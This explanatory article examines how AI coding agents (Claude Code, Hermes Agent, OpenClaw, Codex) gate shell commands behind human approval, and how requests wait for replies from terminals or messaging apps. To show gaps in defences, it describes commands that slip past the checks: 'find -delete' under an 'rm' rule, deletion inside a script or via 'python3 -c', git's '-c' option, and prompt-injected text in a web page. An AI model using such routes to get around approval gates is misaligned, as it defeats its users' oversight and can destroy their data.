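# Human approval of AI agents' shell commands: prompts at the terminal and requests that wait for a reply

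## What is a confirmation gate, and when does it ask?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools in a loop. Many agents can use the shell, the command line through which a program can move files, install software, stop services or delete a directory and its contents. Developers therefore often provide a confirmation gate, a point at which a command stops until a person allows or denies it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one. So do OpenClaw, an assistant that people can instruct from messaging apps or their own machine, and Hermes Agent, a similar assistant from Nous Research. They differ in which commands they stop, and OpenClaw, as of November 2026, requests approval for none until its owner changes the settings.

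### From the model to the shell

A language model produces only text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls the program that turns this text into actions a "harness". The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions it specifies, and sends back the results, repeating these steps until the work is done.

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a full disk. The model looks through the home directory, chooses an old project to delete, and replies with a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool (here the shell) and supplies its input (here the command `rm -r ~/old-project`). The program `rm` deletes files, `-r` makes it delete a directory and everything in it, and `~` means the user's home directory. `rm` doesn't move files to a recycle bin, so without a backup the project is lost once the command has run.

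When the model's reply arrives, the command in it has not yet run. The harness extracts the command as text and checks it against its rules. If the rules permit the command, the harness runs it in a separate shell process and includes the output in the next request to the model. If the rules forbid it, the model gets an error message instead of output. If the rules require human approval, the harness holds the tool call and asks a person whether to run it.

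The agent's model has no say in that comparison. In Joshi's account of the harness the model is an untrusted component: "its reply is a request, not a decision". Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, build their own harness on the same separation, between actions that a model proposes and execution that the host program authorises. The separation matters most when the model is mistaken, or has followed instructions that an attacker planted in a web page. Planted text can change which command the model proposes. It cannot rewrite the code that checks the command, so long as that code ignores claims of permission in the model's own words. (A tool call whose description reads "already approved" is among the cases that Joshi wants builders to test.)

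A model may also decline to propose a command, but this is a separate safeguard and less predictable than a gate. Nous Research's *Security*, the Hermes documentation page on these controls, distinguishes the two. Hermes has a guard that stops the agent from restarting its own gateway, the long-running process that connects it to messaging apps, and switching to another model does not change that guard's policy. Such gates are common. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* lists Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent Goose as products that enforce approvals in code. Some gates use a second model, a permission classifier, to assess doubtful commands, but the harness still determines when to use it and what effect its verdict can have.

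### The order of the checks

Most harnesses check a command against rules first and ask a person only if the rules don't settle it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as three stages: rules that block a command unconditionally, then rules that allow it, then a person for whatever remains. Claude Code adds "ask" rules, which always prompt the user. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, according to Anthropic's documentation of May 2026. A shell command that no rule covers generally needs approval, unless Claude Code recognises it as read-only.

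The order in which the harness checks its rules can determine whether a command runs. The owner of the full disk might allow all `rm` commands for convenience and later add a rule against deleting anything in the home directory. A harness that checks prohibitions first would then block `rm -r ~/old-project`, while one that checks permissions first would allow it before reaching the prohibition. Anthropic states that deny rules in Claude Code apply even in the mode that bypasses permission questions. According to its guide for developers, no allow rule can approve a removal that Claude Code recognises as aimed at a critical path.

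Hermes has two sets of unconditional blocks, which Nous Research describes in a copy of the page from 25 November 2026. One is a fixed blocklist built into the program. It covers commands such as `rm -rf /`, which wipes the whole file system, commands that format the running system's disk or overwrite a physical disk with zeros, and the fork bomb, a one-line command that multiplies itself until the machine stops responding. No setting lifts this list, and it applies even when the user has turned approvals off or answered "always" to an earlier question. Hermes also blocks a command if it cannot determine where the quotation marks begin and end. Anyone who legitimately needs a blocked command must run it outside the agent.

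The other set is a list of deny rules that the user writes as wildcard patterns. The pattern `git push --force*` blocks `git push --force origin main` but not `git push origin main`. Hermes compares each pattern with the whole command and with any individual programs it can identify in the command, so `sudo *` also blocks `/usr/bin/sudo -n id`, and simple disguises such as `git pu""sh` do not get around a rule. Nous Research warns that a rule about a program's name is not a guarantee, because the matching cannot resolve arbitrary variables, aliases, renamed programs or scripts. A rule against `rm *` would block the example command but not `find ~/old-project -delete`, which has much the same effect and would go on to the later checks.

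The gate checks saved permissions only after it has checked the blocks. A saved permission, or standing permission, is a rule that lets later matching commands run without a question. People usually create one by choosing an "always" option when they answer a prompt. Joshi made "refusals first" a requirement for every harness, then tested Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop harness, and found that it did not meet the requirement. One failure Joshi lists for this kind of check is an old "always allow" that overrides a newer prohibition. This is one builder's assessment of one program, with no second rater, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

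### A list of dangers or a list of permissions

A harness still needs a way to choose which of the remaining commands to ask about. Hermes compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns and runs it without asking if nothing matches. The list includes `rm -r`, `DROP TABLE` (which deletes a database table), `chmod 777` (which lets every user of the machine change a file), writes to the system configuration in `/etc/`, and `curl ... | sh` (which downloads a script and runs it unread).

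Whether a match produces a question depends on the mode. In "manual" mode, Hermes asks a person each time. In "smart" mode, the default in the copy of 25 November 2026, a second model approves commands it judges low-risk and denies those it judges truly dangerous. Hermes then asks a person only about the uncertain ones, so with the default settings the owner of `~/old-project` may not see the question.

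OpenClaw can instead start from a list of permitted commands. Its "security" setting determines which commands are eligible to run, which can be none ("deny"), those on an allowlist ("allowlist") or any ("full"). Its "ask" setting determines when OpenClaw asks a person, which can be never ("off"), when the allowlist has no match ("on-miss") or for every command, even those with standing permission ("always"). OpenClaw's *Permission modes*, in a copy of 27 November 2026, combines the two settings into five named modes. If no allowlist entry covers the example command, the modes treat it as follows.

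| Mode | Security / ask | What happens to `rm -r ~/old-project` |
|---|---|---|
| deny | deny / off | OpenClaw blocks it, like every other command |
| allowlist | allowlist / off | OpenClaw blocks it without a question |
| ask | allowlist / on-miss | A person gets the question |
| auto | allowlist / on-miss | A reviewing model allows it, denies it or passes it to a person |
| full | full / off | It runs |

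OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, in a copy of 25 November 2026, gives the defaults as "full" and "off" for commands that run directly on a machine. A new installation would therefore delete the project without asking. Owners who want to be asked have to change this, either in the general configuration or in a separate policy on the machine that runs the commands. Outside sessions with full permission, the stricter of the two applies.

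The allowlist follows an old principle of computer security. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) traces it to Saltzer and Schroeder, who argued in 1975 that access should rest on "permission rather than exclusion", so that lack of access is the default. An allowlist therefore stops a command that takes a form nobody foresaw, while a list of dangerous commands lets it run. The allowlist also leads to more questions, many of them about odd but harmless commands.

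Neither list applies to the contents of a script. Suppose the agent writes a file, `tidy.py`, that deletes the old project with Python's own file functions, and then proposes `python3 tidy.py`. That command contains none of the patterns that Nous Research publishes. The company describes the same gap in a Hermes tool that runs Python scripts, because Hermes doesn't check the scripts' direct file operations against the pattern list. In sessions on messaging apps, Hermes therefore asks once about the whole script. In a local session where the user typed the request and is present to answer, Hermes can ask only about shell commands that the script sends through Hermes's own terminal function.

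An OpenClaw allowlist without an entry for Python would usefully stop `python3 tidy.py`, but in "ask" mode the person then has to open the file to learn what they are approving. A plain entry for `python3` removes this protection, because it covers every script on the machine. Owners can narrow an entry to particular arguments, so that `python3 safe.py` passes and `python3 other.py` does not, but such a rule checks only the file's name, not its contents. A plain entry also allows code typed directly into the command, as in `python3 -c` followed by a program, unless the owner switches on a stricter setting, which is off by default in the same copy.

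Commands meant only to read can also run hidden programs. Joshi points out that a repository, the folder where a version-control tool keeps a project's history, can be set up so that checking its status runs a program specified in the repository. Joshi's rule is that a command should run without approval only if the harness interprets every character exactly as the shell will. Crewroom did not meet this requirement either.

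### Why a sandbox is a different protection

All these checks read a command before it runs, whereas a sandbox restricts what the command can do while it runs, whatever its text. According to University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code, updated in August 2026, Claude Code evaluates permission rules before a tool starts, and the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox on the command and every process it launches. If the sandbox makes the old project read-only, `tidy.py` fails just as `rm -r` does.

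A sandbox, however, permits or forbids operations on paths without regard to what the user wants to keep. If the agent may write to the home directory, the example command succeeds. The gate exists for actions like this, which the sandbox allows but the user might refuse.

Hermes does not check commands against its dangerous-command patterns, and so does not ask for approval, when it runs them in a Docker container (a closed-off environment with its own file system) or in one of several cloud sandboxes, because destructive commands there cannot harm the host machine. It still checks commands that it runs on another computer over a remote login. Users can still lose work inside a container. In the persistent mode that Nous Research documents, the container's home directory survives from one session to the next, so `rm -r ~/old-project` would delete a project stored there without Hermes asking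 first. A container also does not protect a password that the user has passed into it, since code inside can read the password and send it elsewhere. The user's own deny rules still apply in containers, so the user can forbid particular commands there.

In other products, whether the agent asks depends partly on the sandbox. OpenAI says that under the "on-request" approval policy in Codex, its coding agent, the agent works freely inside its sandbox and asks when it needs to go outside it. Codex would then ask before deleting the old project only if the folder lay outside the area where it may write. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar mode that runs sandboxed commands without asking, but deny rules still apply, and it must still ask before running `rm` on the home directory itself or another critical path.

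### Who is there to answer

When the rules require a person's approval, the harness's next step depends on whether someone is available. If the user who asked for the tidy disk is at the terminal, the harness can show an interactive prompt, which is a confirmation question in the session itself, and wait a few seconds for a keystroke.

In an asynchronous approval, the user is away from the session but reachable, for example because they sent the request from a phone and then went to lunch. The harness stores the question as a pending approval and sends it to a messaging app. The user may answer much later, and can see little of what the agent was doing.

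The tidying may instead be a job that the agent runs every night at three, with no way for anyone to reply. Asking for approval is pointless in such an unattended run, so the harness has to apply a fallback that someone chose in advance. Hermes has separate settings for scheduled jobs, one-off commands and requests from other programs. In the copy of 25 November 2026, each setting blocks dangerous commands by default.

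A single conversation can pass through all three situations in a day, so it is risky to record the user as present for the whole conversation. Joshi recommends deciding again for each turn, meaning the work set off by one message, and counting a turn as watched only if a person sent that message. A scheduled task that runs at night would then count as unattended, even in a chat where the user was typing all afternoon, and the harness would refuse the deletion at once.

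## How does the prompt work when a user is at the terminal?

When the user is at the terminal, the harness can show a prompt in the window where the agent has been working and hold the command until the user presses a key. Suppose Hermes is in manual mode and the model proposes `rm -rf ~/old-project`, where the `f` turns off `rm`'s own confirmation prompts. Hermes detects a recursive deletion and prints a prompt instead of running the command. In Nous Research's example, the prompt contains the warning "DANGEROUS COMMAND: recursive delete", the command, and four possible answers: once, session, always and deny (the default).

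The task pauses in the meantime, because the harness doesn't send the model another request until it can include either the command's output or the user's refusal.

Anthropic's documentation (copy of 31 October 2026) gives an example of Claude Code's prompt, which shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, a notice that the command requires approval, and a list of answers. The user should read the command rather than the description, because the command is what Claude Code will run. The prompt appears mainly in Manual mode. According to Anthropic's page on permission modes (copy of 24 November 2026), interactive sessions start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In auto mode, a permission classifier reviews most shell commands in the user's place.

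When answering yes or no, a user can press Tab and type a comment. With "No", the comment reaches the model as the reason for the refusal, and the agent continues. With "Yes", Claude Code runs the command first and sends the comment after the result, so any condition has to go with a "No". For example, if a command would delete photos, a user who answers "Yes" and adds "but keep the photos" has approved the deletion.

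### Refusing a command or stopping the work

In Claude Code, answering "No" without a comment ends the agent's turn if the prompt came from the main conversation. Codex gives the user two ways to refuse, according to a March 2026 copy of a guide on the documentation host Mintlify. "Decline" sends the agent an error, after which it may try an alternative, while "cancel turn" stops the work. The guide isn't OpenAI's own, so the wording in the product may differ.

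Someone who refuses `rm -rf ~/old-project` may object to that one command or to deleting the project at all. If the agent learns only that the command failed, it could next propose `find ~/old-project -delete`. Hermes has a pattern for that form too, so in manual mode it would ask the user again about a deletion they had already refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems let people reject an approach as well as a single action. Claude Code's comment field partly allows this, but only for users who type the reason.

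In the copy of 23 November 2026, OpenClaw describes a shell tool that returns immediately with an identifier for the pending approval, rather than holding the tool call open. Its terminal interface accepts answers only for plugin requests, so a user at the terminal has to approve shell commands elsewhere, such as in the web interface or a chat. Being at the terminal changes the approval mechanism less in OpenClaw than in the other three products.

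### What each answer authorises

All four products have an answer that covers a single command. They differ in the wider answers. The Codex column follows the Mintlify guide.

| Reach of the answer | Hermes Agent | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This command only | once | Yes | allow-once | accept |
| The rest of the session | session: commands that match the same pattern | Yes, and switch to auto mode: a classifier reviews later commands | no such answer | accept for session: identical operations |
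| Future sessions as well | always: the saved pattern, in every session | Yes, and don't ask again: the rule named in the option, in this repository | allow-always: an entry on the allowlist | accept and add to policy: similar commands |
| None | deny | No | deny | decline, or cancel turn |

In the example, choosing "once" deletes `~/old-project`, and the prompt returns if the agent proposes the same deletion again. Choosing "session" allows the pattern shown on the screen until the session ends. The pattern shown is recursive deletion, with no folder specified. Taken literally, this means that a user who picks "session" to delete `~/old-project` also allows the agent to run `rm -rf ~/photos` later in the session.

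When the user chooses "Always", Hermes saves the permission in its configuration file, which it loads at every start. An entry can hold the exact text of a command, a wildcard pattern such as `podman *`, or the name of a whole class of dangerous commands. An entry that names a class also applies in unattended runs, which the prompt doesn't mention. Hermes would normally block the nightly job from the earlier example from deleting anything recursively, but it allows the deletion if the user once saved that class from the terminal.

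Claude Code saves the permission as a rule in a settings file at the root of the repository, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository. Outside a repository, and in some other cases, it stores the rule elsewhere. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

OpenAI's *Rules*, in a copy of 26 May 2026, defines "allow" in Codex as running a command outside the sandbox without a prompt, so a saved permission removes both protections. When a user adds a command to the allow list from the terminal, it is saved in a file in their home directory that Codex reads on future runs. Codex may also propose a rule based on a prefix, the first words of a command. Accepting the prefix `rm -r`, for example, would let Codex recursively delete any folder that the user's account can write to, outside the sandbox. OpenAI tells users to review the proposed prefix carefully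 before they accept it.

How often Codex asks depends on its approval policy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (copy of 7 June 2026) describes a stricter policy, "untrusted", under which only known-safe read operations run automatically. Under this policy, Codex would ask about the deletion even if the old project were inside the workspace. The user would therefore see more prompts and have more chances to save an answer.

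Claude Code's "switch to auto mode" is an unusual answer because it approves one command and also changes who judges later ones. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as `Bash(*)` and `Bash(python*)`, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. (Bash is the shell Claude Code uses on most systems.) Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` stay in force. The option doesn't appear when one of the user's own "ask" rules caused the prompt, since auto mode would show that prompt anyway.

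In some tools, revoking a permission takes effect more slowly than granting it. Claude Code applies a change made in its permissions dialog from the next tool call, even in the middle of a turn. Hermes reads its list of approved patterns at startup, so a pattern deleted from the file stays approved in a running session until the user restarts Hermes or answers "always" to another prompt. Nous Research advises users who remove a pattern for safety reasons to restart Hermes.

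### How "always" comes to cover more than the user saw

When a user saves a rule after reading one command, the rule usually also matches commands they have never seen. In Anthropic's example, the prompt shows the command `npm test` and offers the option "don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule also permits `npm test` with any further arguments. `npm test` runs whatever test command the project's configuration file specifies, and that file can change after the user saves the rule.

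Rules for interpreters reach furthest. An interpreter is a program, such as Python or Node, that executes code given to it. Say the agent proposes `python3 sizes.py`, a script that lists the largest folders on the full disk. The user opens the file, finds nothing wrong with it and allows Python permanently to avoid the next question. If the saved rule names only `python3`, it is as broad as a plain `python3` entry on OpenClaw's allowlist, and it also matches this:

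`python3 -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/home/ana/old-project')"`

Here `rmtree` deletes a directory and everything in it, and the harness runs the command without prompting the user. The same rule would allow code that reads a password file and sends it to a stranger. The user's inspection of `sizes.py` was sound, but it didn't cover either of these cases.

Hermes can produce the same result from a single keystroke. One of the classes it can save is "script execution via heredoc", in which a script's text is written directly into a shell command. A user who answers "always" to one harmless script of this kind saves the class and so approves all the others.

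Programs other than interpreters can have this property too. Anthropic warns about tools that start other programs inside a development environment. For example, the rule `Bash(devbox run *)` matches anything after `run`, including `devbox run rm -rf .`, which tries to delete the current directory. A rule like `Bash(git * main)` can also allow other programs to run, because the asterisk covers git's `-c` option, which makes git run a program of the caller's choice. Anthropic advises putting the asterisk after the word that determines what the program does, as in `git log *`, and writing a separate rule for each command run through a tool like devbox.

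### What the tools refuse to save

Developers have limited what a saved answer can cover in different ways. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve the command once or write a rule by hand. When the user saves permission for a chain such as `git status && npm test`, Claude Code stores a rule for each part that needed approval, here `npm test`, rather than for the whole chain. It saves at most five rules this way. Broad rules don't cover some commands. For example, `Bash(find *)` doesn't approve a `find` command that deletes files, and the user has to write a rule for that exact command to stop the prompts.

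When a user answers "allow-always" to a command that starts with a wrapper, a program whose only job is to start another program under some condition, OpenClaw saves the path of the inner program. For `timeout 60 rm -r ~/old-project`, which stops the deletion after a minute, it saves the path of `rm`, because an entry for `timeout` would permit any command with `timeout` in front of it. If OpenClaw can't safely identify the inner program, it saves nothing. By default, the entry for `rm` still covers any arguments. If the owner has turned on `strictInlineEval`, a stricter setting for code typed directly into a command, "allow-always" doesn't save commands that contain such code, but it can still save ordinary script runs.

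Codex splits simple chains of commands before it applies its rules, so permission for `git add` doesn't extend to `git add . && rm -rf /`. If the chain contains variables, wildcards or redirection, Codex doesn't try to split it and treats the whole script as one command beginning with `bash -lc`. This is cautious unless a user has saved `bash -lc` as an allowed prefix, which would allow every script that Codex doesn't split.

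Hermes can suggest permissions based on the user's history. The command `hermes approvals suggest` searches the session database, by default over the last 90 days, for commands that Hermes classed as dangerous but that still ran. It groups them into patterns and ranks them by how often the user approved them. In Nous Research's example, the list includes `git push *` with 14 approvals and a group of Docker commands with nine. Hermes changes nothing until the user picks entries by number and applies them.

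Some classes of command never appear in these proposals, however often the user has approved them. They include recursive deletion (such as `rm -rf build/`), commands run with administrator rights (`sudo`), writes to disks, edits to credentials, downloads piped into a shell and the dropping of database tables. This fits a recommendation by Salerno and colleagues not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may only reflect fatigue. However, the exclusion applies only to suggestions. Nous Research's sample prompt offers "always" for the deletion of `~/old-project`, and a user can choose it the first time the prompt appears.

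### How many users have standing permissions

Wide permissions are common, at least in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule that allows some shell command. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have interpreter rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice.

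It is unclear from the wording whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active command-line users or only of those with rules. In the first case, they add up to 48%, and nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one that permits arbitrary code. In the second, about 2.5% of active users allowed every command and about 21% had an interpreter rule. Either way, more than a fifth of active users could have had code run on their machines without a prompt.

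The 49.5% counts rules that people created by hand, so it doesn't measure how often they choose "don't ask again" at a prompt. Separately, 62% of users had either chosen that answer for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permission questions, but Anthropic doesn't give a figure for each.

It also reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. This is a share of sessions, not people, so someone who opens twenty sessions a day counts twenty times. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments such as containers, but it doesn't say how many of these sessions ran in one. The lack of prompts would be much less worrying if most of them did.

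Anthropic published these numbers to support its decision to make auto mode the default on several plans from 14 August 2026, and no outsider has checked them. They also cover only the period before that change. A user who had an interpreter rule in June and now starts in auto mode still has the rule, but it has no effect until they switch to another mode.

### What the user's presence adds

A prompt at the terminal appears below everything that led up to it. If the agent listed the contents of `~/old-project` before proposing to delete it, the list and the user's own request are a few lines above the prompt. This context matters because people judge a command partly by whether it suits the task. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant requests that did not match the task, and 63.6% said they looked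 more closely at unexpected ones.

The user can also question the agent before deciding. One interviewee responds to deletion requests by asking "why do you want to delete this?" and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deletion personally. In Claude Code, that user could answer "No" and type the question as the comment. Running `rm` by hand afterwards gives the agent no standing permission. Among survey respondents, 69.2% reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping an agent while it works. The percentages are a rough guide to what practitioners do, because participants described their own habits and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and online forums.

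Users at the terminal don't always pay attention to the prompt. In the same survey, 33.6% said they skim permission requests and 20.6% said they approve by default. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, most of the 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command at a prompt in front of them.

A user who reads the prompt can refuse the command before it changes the project. Interrupting is less useful after the command has started, because `rm` can empty a small directory in well under a second. A user who answers "once" and then presses the interrupt key will usually be too late.

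## How does a request wait for a reply from a messaging app?

Suppose Ana, the owner of the full disk, messages the agent from her phone and then goes to lunch. On her machine at home, the agent proposes `rm -r ~/old-project`, and the rules require her approval. At a terminal, the command and the answer share one window, so a keystroke clearly belongs to the command on screen. A reply from a messaging app is a separate message that may arrive twenty minutes later, mixed in with other messages, or come from a second approver. The harness therefore has to match each reply to the right command.

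### The states of a request

A pending approval works as a state machine, meaning a fixed set of states with a list of permitted moves between them. OpenClaw's *Multi-surface operator approvals*, a design note from July 2026, has five states. Every request starts as "pending" and moves exactly once:

- to "allowed", if an approver explicitly approves it;
- to "denied", if an approver refuses it, if the gateway has nowhere to send it, or if a trusted component returns a garbled answer;
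- to "expired", if the deadline passes;
- to "cancelled", if someone stops the agent's run or the gateway shuts down.

The command can run only if the request is in the "allowed" state. A request can't leave any of the four final states, so an expired request can't later be approved.

The list has no "delivered" state. OpenClaw's design tracks delivery separately because the gateway may send one request to several places. For example, Ana's Telegram message may arrive in a second while a colleague's Slack message fails.

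For Ana's request, a record modelled on OpenClaw's would look roughly like this.

| Field | Ana's request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ID | `a7f3` (real ones are longer) | Matches a reply to this request |
| Command as shown to approvers | `rm -r ~/old-project` | Tells them what they are deciding |
| Session | Ana's chat with the agent | Shows where the request came from |
| Permitted answers | allow once, allow always, deny | Lets the gateway reject any other answer |
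| Created, expires | 12:04, 12:34 | Sets the deadline |
| Status | pending | Shows whether an answer can still count |
| Answer, approver, time | empty | Preserves the decision |
| Gateway run | a label for the current process | Identifies requests left over from before a restart |

OpenClaw lets a plugin offer fewer choices than usual for a particular request, and the gateway then rejects any answer that was not among them.

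OpenClaw's design stores only a cleaned-up version of the command for approvers to read. The version that the machine will execute, including its environment and any passwords, stays in the memory of the running process. This protects the passwords, but the executable version is lost if the process restarts.

### Keeping the tool call open

Claude Code can also send its terminal permission prompts to a phone. Anthropic's *Channels reference*, in a copy of 30 May 2026, describes a "channel", a small program that runs on the same machine as a Claude Code session and passes messages between the session and an outside service such as Telegram. Channels were then a research preview, and relaying permission prompts required Claude Code version 2.1.81 or later.

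When `rm -r ~/old-project` needs approval, the usual dialog opens in the terminal at home and the session waits. If the channel has opted in, Claude Code also sends it the tool's name, a description and preview of the command, and a request ID such as `kmbqt`. The channel forwards the request to Ana's phone. She replies `yes kmbqt`, the channel converts her reply into a verdict, and Claude Code applies the verdict if the ID matches an open request. The terminal dialog stays open, so someone at home could answer it instead. Claude Code applies whichever answer arrives first and closes the other prompt.

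The ID is five lowercase letters, excluding `l`, which is easy to confuse with `1` or `I` on a phone. There are 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, possible IDs. The channel has to check separately that the sender is allowed to answer.

Ana's reply has to follow the format exactly. If she types only "yes", the channel in Anthropic's example passes it to the model as an ordinary chat message, and the dialog stays open. While the agent is busy, Claude Code holds new messages until the next turn, so the model may not see her "yes" until someone answers the dialog. If she gets the format right but mistypes the ID, Claude Code drops the verdict without telling her. In both cases she could wrongly believe that she had approved the deletion.

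A remote answer covers one tool call, so Ana can't use it to save a standing permission from her phone. Questions about whether to trust a project or connect a new tool server appear only at the terminal. While the dialog is open, the agent can't do other work in that session. Anthropic recommends separate sessions for independent streams of events, so Ana could have a second session working while the first one waits.

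Hermes also waits for a reply. In messaging sessions, according to Nous Research (copy of 25 November 2026), it sends the details of the dangerous command to the chat and accepts a plain reply. "Yes", "ok" and "go" are among the words that approve the command, and "no" and "cancel" are among those that deny it. These are much easier to type than `yes kmbqt`, but they don't identify the request. If a poor connection delays Ana's "ok" until the first request has expired and Hermes has sent another about a different folder, Hermes can't tell from the wording which folder she meant. Buttons, which Hermes offers on Discord, could avoid this problem if each belongs to a single request.

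Airlock's *Approvals and Audit* describes the same approach in a small tool that sits between an agent and the tools it calls. Airlock saves the request, notifies the user through Telegram, Slack or another service, and keeps the agent's connection open until an answer arrives. The agent needs no special support, because waiting for approval looks like a slow tool call.

Like a prompt at the terminal, holding the call open also keeps the model from going on to its next step on the assumption that the old project is gone. But the session can't continue during the wait, and the waiting process has to keep running through Ana's whole lunch.

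### Returning at once with an ID

OpenClaw took the other route for at least part of 2026. In May, OpenClaw already documented the shell tool mentioned earlier, which returns an approval ID at once. In Ana's case the sequence is:

1. The model proposes `rm -r ~/old-project`.
2. The gateway stores the request, and the tool returns the ID `a7f3` in place of the command's output.
3. The model carries on. It can look for other large folders, or tell Ana that it needs her approval and end its turn.
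4. Ana replies `/approve a7f3 allow-once`, and OpenClaw runs the command.
5. OpenClaw posts an "Exec finished" message with the same ID to the session and starts a follow-up turn, in which the model reads the outcome and can report it to Ana.

The agent can work while it waits, but the model has to keep track of a command that may not run. After step 2, it might wrongly tell Ana that the disk is tidy, or start a large download before the space is free. It also needs to be told when a request is denied or times out. In version 2026.6.9, OpenClaw posted a denial back to the main agent's session so that the agent could stop waiting, but in the May documentation, a request that timed out did not wake the agent. By the copy of 23 November, OpenClaw started a follow-up turn after a timeout too, at least for main agents whose session it could resume.

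If Ana started the task from Telegram, OpenClaw sends the outcome of the follow-up turn there. If the session isn't linked to an outside chat, the outcome stays in the session, and Ana will see it only when she next opens that session.

OpenClaw's pages differ on whether this is still the normal behaviour. According to the copy of 23 November, the tool returns at once. But in a copy of the main approvals page from two days later, ordinary agent runs wait for the decision and receive the result in the same turn, provided that OpenClaw can deliver the request. Only diagnostic and export commands that explicitly request asynchronous execution still use the follow-up turn. The second account is more likely to be current, since it describes the follow-up turn as a remaining exception.

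| | Claude Code with a channel | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw, asynchronous | OpenClaw, ordinary runs (25 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Stays open | Stays open | Returns with an ID | Stays open |
| Agent in the meantime | Waits | Waits | Can do other work or end its turn | Waits |
| Typed approval | `yes kmbqt` | `yes` | `/approve a7f3 allow-once` | `/approve a7f3 allow-once` |
| Model learns the outcome from | The tool result | The tool result | A follow-up turn | The tool result |

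With the waiting design, a request lasts no longer than the turn that produced it. For commands on a connected machine, according to OpenClaw, closing or cancelling the turn invalidates the request, and a late approval can't restart it. With the asynchronous design, Ana's approval would still have run the command even if the agent had finished its turn long before she replied.

### Where OpenClaw sends the request

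Owners can have OpenClaw forward approval requests to the chat the session came from, to a fixed list of destinations, or to both. In many messaging apps, an approver can also answer with `/approve` in the chat where the task started, without forwarding. Some apps also show buttons. On Telegram, OpenClaw by default sends the request to the approvers' private chats, even if Ana started the clean-up from a group. If no one receives the buttons, OpenClaw posts the full `/approve` command in the original chat so that someone can still answer the request.

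A button has to carry the request's ID as hidden data, and some apps limit how much data a button can hold. The July design gives each request a second, fixed-length reference for such buttons. It forbids channels to shorten the ID or the reference, because two open requests might then share the same shortened ID, and Ana's tap could approve the wrong command.

The model can pass Ana the `/approve` instruction from a real request, but an ID that the model makes up won't approve anything. A real ID and the web link that contains it only identify the request. They don't give anyone the right to approve it, so the gateway still checks who is answering.

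Requests can also come from a session that Ana isn't watching, such as that of a second agent to which the main agent has handed the clean-up. The July design also shows the request in the sessions responsible for the second agent, up to a total of 64 sessions. All of them refer to one record, so an answer in any session settles the request for all of them. The request doesn't enter the text that the main agent's model reads, and it doesn't wake that agent.

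### When two events collide

The request, the reply and the deadline are handled separately, so the result can depend on which of two events happens first. Programmers call this fault a race condition, and OpenClaw's developers have fixed several.

OpenClaw's shell tool originally returned a request's ID without waiting for the gateway to register the request. If Ana replied quickly, her approval could reach the gateway before the request was registered. The gateway would then find no request called `a7f3` and reject her approval.

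The source code of OpenClaw (2026) contains the fix, dated 13 February, which splits the exchange into two phases. In the first, the tool submits the request, and the gateway stores it and confirms that the ID is valid. The tool returns the ID only after that confirmation. In the second, the tool asks the gateway for the decision, which may take a long time.

Because the exchange is split, Ana could answer after the first phase but before the tool asks for the decision. The gateway therefore keeps an answered request for 15 seconds so that the tool can still find the decision. If a tool registers the same ID again while the request is pending, the second registration waits for the same decision as the first. If the gateway still holds an answer under that ID, it returns an error so that a new command can't pick up an old approval.

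**Two people answer at once.** Ben, a colleague who is also an approver, denies the deletion in the web interface just as Ana approves it on Telegram. A badly written gateway would read the request's status and write the new one in separate steps. It could read "pending" for both answers, and the command might run even though the record ended up as "denied".

The July design checks and writes in a single database operation, a technique called compare-and-set. In simplified form, Ana's approval becomes:

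```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET status = 'allowed'
WHERE id = 'a7f3'
  AND status = 'pending'
  AND expires_at > current_time;
```

If Ana's statement runs first, the status is no longer "pending" when Ben's runs, so his changes nothing. The gateway then reads the record and reports to Ben that Ana approved the request. The February code also rejected a second answer, but only within one process, because it kept requests in that process's memory. Now that the database is the single authority, a second answer is rejected from any phone, browser or chat connected to it.

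"First answer wins" settles the request, but it can still let a harmful command run. Ben may have refused because the folder contains something he needs, but the command runs anyway if an approval arrived a millisecond earlier. Letting a refusal override an earlier approval would help only if the gateway also delayed approved commands, because it can't restore the folder once `rm` has run. A team that wants both people to agree needs a gate that requires two approvals.

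The last condition in the statement covers the case where Ana replies just as her request expires. At exactly 12:34 by the gateway's clock, the request has already expired, whatever time her phone shows.

In the February code, the function that recorded an answer relied on a timer to close the request and didn't check the clock itself. Timers can run late, for instance if Ana's machine goes to sleep at 12:20 and wakes at 12:50. If the machine then processed her reply before the overdue timer, the function would have accepted an answer sixteen minutes past the deadline. The July design compares the stored deadline with the clock whenever anything reads, awaits or answers the request, and uses timers only to wake the waiting process.

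An approval that the gateway accepts at 12:33:59 does not expire a second later while OpenClaw hands the command over for execution. The handover has its own time limit.

**A lost confirmation.** Ana taps "Allow" on the train, and the gateway records her answer, but the train enters a tunnel before the confirmation reaches her phone. The phone can't determine whether her answer arrived, so OpenClaw's mobile apps disable the buttons, read the record again and show the stored answer, whether it is Ana's or Ben's.

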